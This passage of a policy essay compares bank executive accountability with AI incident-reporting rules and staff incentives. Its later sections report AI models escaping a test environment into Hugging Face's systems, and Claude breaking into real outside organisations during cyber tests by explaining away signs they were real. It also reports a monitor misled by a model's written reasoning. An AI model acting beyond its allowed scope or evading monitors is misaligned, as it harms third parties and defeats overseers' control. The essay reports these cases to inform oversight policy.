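Deferring a bonus should make people more careful if they expect a failure to come to light, and the bank to trace it to them, before the last payment. It also makes the bonus worth less to them. To someone who values money 10% less for each year's delay, £100 in four years is worth about £66 today, and £100 in seven years about £48. A bank that wants to hire this person must offer a larger bonus or a higher salary. It can't reduce salary after a failure, so a longer delay can leave it with less to take back. The Bank of England says banks have been moving pay from bonuses into fixed pay, and hopes that shorter deferral will help reverse this.

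The 70% figure is evidence of when problems surface, but it doesn't show whether deferral prevented any. The PRA says the senior managers' rules are "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer, but the PRA helps run that system. TSB's launch failed even though Abarca had a written list of responsibilities and senior managers' long-term awards were subject to seven years' deferral. That is only one case, and outsiders rarely hear about launches that worried executives postponed.

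Critics also say the regulators seldom punish anyone. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* quotes an FCA response reporting 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, but an investigation may end without a penalty. If a careless manager had a one in ten chance of being fined 15% of a year's income, the expected fine would be 1.5% of that income, far less than many bonuses for finishing a project on time. Damage to the manager's career could matter more than the fine.

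### Less paperwork and fewer checks

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a government consultation. Large firms complained that annual certification required thousands of individual assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A minority thought certification reinforced personal accountability below the top level. The government and regulators want to halve the burden of the whole system while keeping senior managers personally accountable.

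In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior posts, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of getting approval first. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let in unsuitable people. The Financial Services and Markets Bill contains the necessary changes to the law, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. The bill was before the House of Commons in late November.

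Another objection is that personal liability and delayed pay put off good candidates. The regulators accept part of this, because they expect shorter deferral to help firms attract and keep talent. One respondent also worried that giving credit for previous experience as a senior manager could create a "closed shop". These views come mostly from firms that would benefit from lighter rules, and they don't show how many people turned down a job. Regulators can reduce some of the difficulty in recruiting without weakening liability. The PRA cut its median time for deciding on senior manager applications from 62 days to 28 within a year, and those managers still have to take reasonable steps.

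### Paying AI staff in shares

British financial firms already have to decide which senior manager answers for the AI they use. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complains that the FCA's recent findings on good practice reveal little about what the regulator expects of firms (Rundle, 2026).

An AI developer could make a named person responsible for each major launch risk without waiting for a law. To avoid an empty assurance like the one at TSB, that person should sign a list of facts, including which tests the team ran, on which version of the model, which planned tests it dropped and who objected. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, such a person would have had to record the testers' doubts and explain in writing why the company was launching anyway.

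Delayed bonuses are harder for AI developers to copy, because these companies pay staff largely in shares. Employees usually gain ownership of the shares over several years, much like a delayed bonus, but the shares' value depends on the company's success, and the company may never pay for much of the harm its products do.

Suppose an engineer is waiting for shares worth $2 million in a company worth $500 billion. If launching on time raises the company's value by 1%, the engineer gains $20,000. If a serious incident costs the company $1 billion, the engineer loses $4,000. A delay that cuts the chance of such an incident from 8% to 3% saves the engineer $200 on average, one hundredth of the gain from launching on time.

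The developer could change this by making part of each share grant depend on conduct. It could cancel the unvested shares of anyone who skipped a required test or concealed a warning. The amount at risk would have to be a much larger fraction of pay than the security portion of Nadella's at Microsoft, and it would need to be fixed in dollars. Otherwise, if the penalty were 1,000 shares and the share price rose from $200 to $800, the same mistake would be penalized by $800,000 instead of $200,000. The developer should reserve such a large penalty for recklessness and concealment and, as in aviation, spare people who promptly report honest mistakes.

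People who leave usually give up their unvested shares, so the company has nothing left to cancel if harm appears later. A rival that hires them may also compensate them for the lost shares. British banking has had rules on such buyouts since 2017, but a single AI developer can't impose rules on its rivals. The developer could require staff to keep some of their shares for a few years after leaving, and reserve the right to take those shares back.

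An executive with the power to cancel shares could use it against an engineer who had delayed a launch for good reasons, so directors who don't manage the product should decide whose shares to cancel. Even they would have little power over a founder who controls the board and already owns shares worth billions.

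## What AI rules now require of developers before and after an incident

The new rules for AI developers in the European Union, California and New York place their duties on the company, whereas British regulators can fine a bank executive who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure. A developer has to report certain incidents within days, and in the EU it also has to decide in advance which executives are responsible for the largest risks. But if a release does harm, the company still decides what happens to the team behind it.

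### Who owns a risk under the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, because these could do harm on a very large scale, a danger the Act calls systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out how a company can meet those duties.

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here.

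A signatory can meet the code's requirement on responsibility by dividing it like this:

- a board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk;
- the executives who run research or product development own the risks from its models, including the response to serious incidents, and assign parts of this to the managers of particular products;
- a different executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors their work;
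- an internal audit function tells the board whether all this is adequate.

This arrangement combines two designs that economists usually present as alternatives. A head of product who wants to launch is also responsible for the risk, which is close to joint responsibility. The monitoring executive has no product to launch, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend.

The code also requires signatories to assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. If a company finds the risks unacceptable, it must add protections and assess the risks again before release. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the monitoring executive's listed duties don't include vetoing a release. The code also requires companies to give the people responsible "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimum, so xAI could sign despite its tiny safety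 team.

Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of this, according to the code, is that staff who assess and reduce systemic risks have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. This provision is the closest any of the three sets of rules comes to dealing with bonuses and promotions, but it is weak. It is one of seven examples, so a company can argue that its culture is healthy without it. It doesn't mention launch dates or usage targets. It would presumably cover a head of product who owns a risk, but it may not cover the engineers who prepare the release.

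Another of the seven examples, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, would be easier to check. But the code doesn't require companies to publish the results, so outsiders may learn as little from them as they did from Boeing's surveys.

### What a company must report

Under the European code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause. It must then update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

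California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers fewer events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they include cases where tampering with a model causes serious harm and cases where a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law also covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

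New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The final version became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It aligns some key definitions with California's but keeps a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Negotiators removed several provisions, including outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

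| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
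| Protection for staff who speak up | Yes, for reports to authorities | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the final act |

European and Californian rules differ widely in how they treat the kinds of harm in the earlier cases. In Europe, the ten-day deadline could apply if a company suspected that its chatbot had led to a user's suicide. Grok's sexualised images could fall under the 15-day deadline if they broke laws that protect fundamental rights. Neither would normally count in California, because nobody lost control of the model and the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

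All of these duties depend on what the company knows. In Europe the deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents will rarely miss a deadline. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to watch police reports, news and social media. They must also keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the information may otherwise be, in the code's words, "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident.

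### Whether the fines make reporting worthwhile

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It doesn't appear to have announced any such fine yet. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties in court.

Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion expects that reporting an incident will cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A fine of $1 million wouldn't make it report, even if the authorities were certain to find out. The European maximum would be $600 million, so reporting would be the cheaper choice if the authorities had more than about a 3% chance of discovering the incident. (This leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when a concealed incident comes to light, which could be larger than either fine.)

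Regulators can also reduce the risks of reporting. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Signatories to the European code recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may not reassure a company's lawyers as much as it should, since several American states are already using OpenAI's public admissions against it in court.

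The deployment team pays none of these fines. A company that is fined could cut the bonuses of the people who launched the product, or of the people who reported the incident, or do nothing. But the European code requires signatories to send the AI Office an unredacted description of how they have allocated responsibility, so after an incident the office can at least ask the executive responsible for the risk what he or she did about it.

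### Protection for employees who speak up

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes "enhanced whistleblower protections" for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law if they have good reason to do so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. An ordinary product engineer may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

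The European code lists non-retaliation as another sign of a healthy culture. It rules out dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad performance reviews as retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The EU's separate whistleblower directive applies regardless of the code.

These protections are all designed for employees who take their concerns to a manager or a public authority. But much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies comes from private organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents. An employee who tells METR too much may have no special protection.

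### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to search its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

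In the tests, Claude was told to break into the computers of fictional companies and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. It cited its "blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This avoided a public quarrel with Irregular but did not make clear which company should have checked the connection.

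In September Anthropic revised the diagnosis. It had found a fourth incident, from January, and had replayed parts of the first three with altered evidence to see whether Claude would behave differently. It now thought the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had been too willing to do harm to finish the task. It also said that what the models had written didn't justify its strong claims about what they believed. It couldn't identify a single root cause, and its checks before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was.

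A British test supports the second diagnosis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but listed the model's failure to respect its limits among the incident's causes. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

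Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to the product it sells, much as "user error" was at Amazon. The company wrote it within a week of finding the incidents and publicly corrected it six weeks later. The European code allows for this by letting developers first report what happened and who was harmed, then follow with an analysis of root causes. California requires much less. A report there must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site. A developer could meet these requirements with a diagnosis that later proves wrong.

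Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company's staff were producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, faster than its review system could check them. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. Their builders used the time to test and repair them, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in training again. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

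This resembles a halt under an error budget, because the builders couldn't add anything new until the old work was sound. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its usual work. Anthropic took these measures before it discovered any of the incidents, and it admits that they left out tests run by outside partners.

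According to the same report, human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic responded by tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. It hasn't announced any effect on anyone's pay or performance review. That is consistent with a blameless approach, and reasonable if the reviewers were overwhelmed, as the rest of the report suggests. It would be less reasonable if someone dismissed warnings to keep a training run on schedule, but the report doesn't say whether that happened.

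Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information with the investigators. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation. OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026, about a month after METR published its report.

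OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a statement on 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

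The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove the access, but it hadn't done so. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new Astra model, and they say colleagues are now "afraid to speak".

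Both sides could be partly right. Korbak may have broken a rule about confidential information while doing work OpenAI had assigned him. He and Wang also report quite different reasons for their dismissals, which fits the company's claim of several violations better than the idea that it was only punishing contact with METR. But those reasons come from the people it dismissed. OpenAI hasn't published its own, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the violations were serious or whether it would have dismissed a product engineer for the same thing.

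OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since the files of such an investigation may describe unreleased models or weaknesses that attackers could use. The effect on other employees depends largely on whether they understand what the three did wrong. An engineer who knows that sending METR an unedited file leads to dismissal, and that sending an edited one doesn't, will edit the file. An engineer who knows only that colleagues lost their jobs after working with outside investigators may send nothing. Just culture in aviation also depends on employees knowing which actions will be punished.

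Written permission of the kind Anthropic describes would help if it specifies what staff may share. The terms that applied to Korbak aren't public. There is also no evidence so far on whether OpenAI's staff have become less willing to raise concerns. OpenAI, which signed the European code, could find out with an anonymous survey, ideally one it could compare with answers from before October.

### What reports lose when staff are afraid

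Fear of blame probably hides fewer AI incidents than it hides mistakes by pilots or nurses, because the models leave records that a company can check without waiting for anyone to confess. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

The records have limits, though. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. One type of automated monitor would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems weren't real. Transcripts also can't show why nobody checked the internet connection or why a reviewer ignored a valid warning. Investigators have to learn that from employees, who have the most to lose by disclosing it.

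The European code puts little pressure on companies to explain their decision to launch. The root cause analysis it requires has to cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The required "chain of events" could include the decision to launch, but a company could probably describe an incident like ChatGPT's April 2025 update without mentioning that its testers had doubts.

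Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is the best evidence that other companies can learn from incident reports. OpenAI had published its account, but California keeps individual reports confidential and will release only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Those summaries may be too vague for another developer to know what to look for. NASA's aviation alerts remove the names but describe the hazard precisely, and the Office of Emergency Services could do the same when an incident reveals a fault that other developers may share.

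Regulators could also require the final report to list skipped checks, dismissed warnings and objections to the release. Employees would answer more honestly if the company had promised them just-culture protections.
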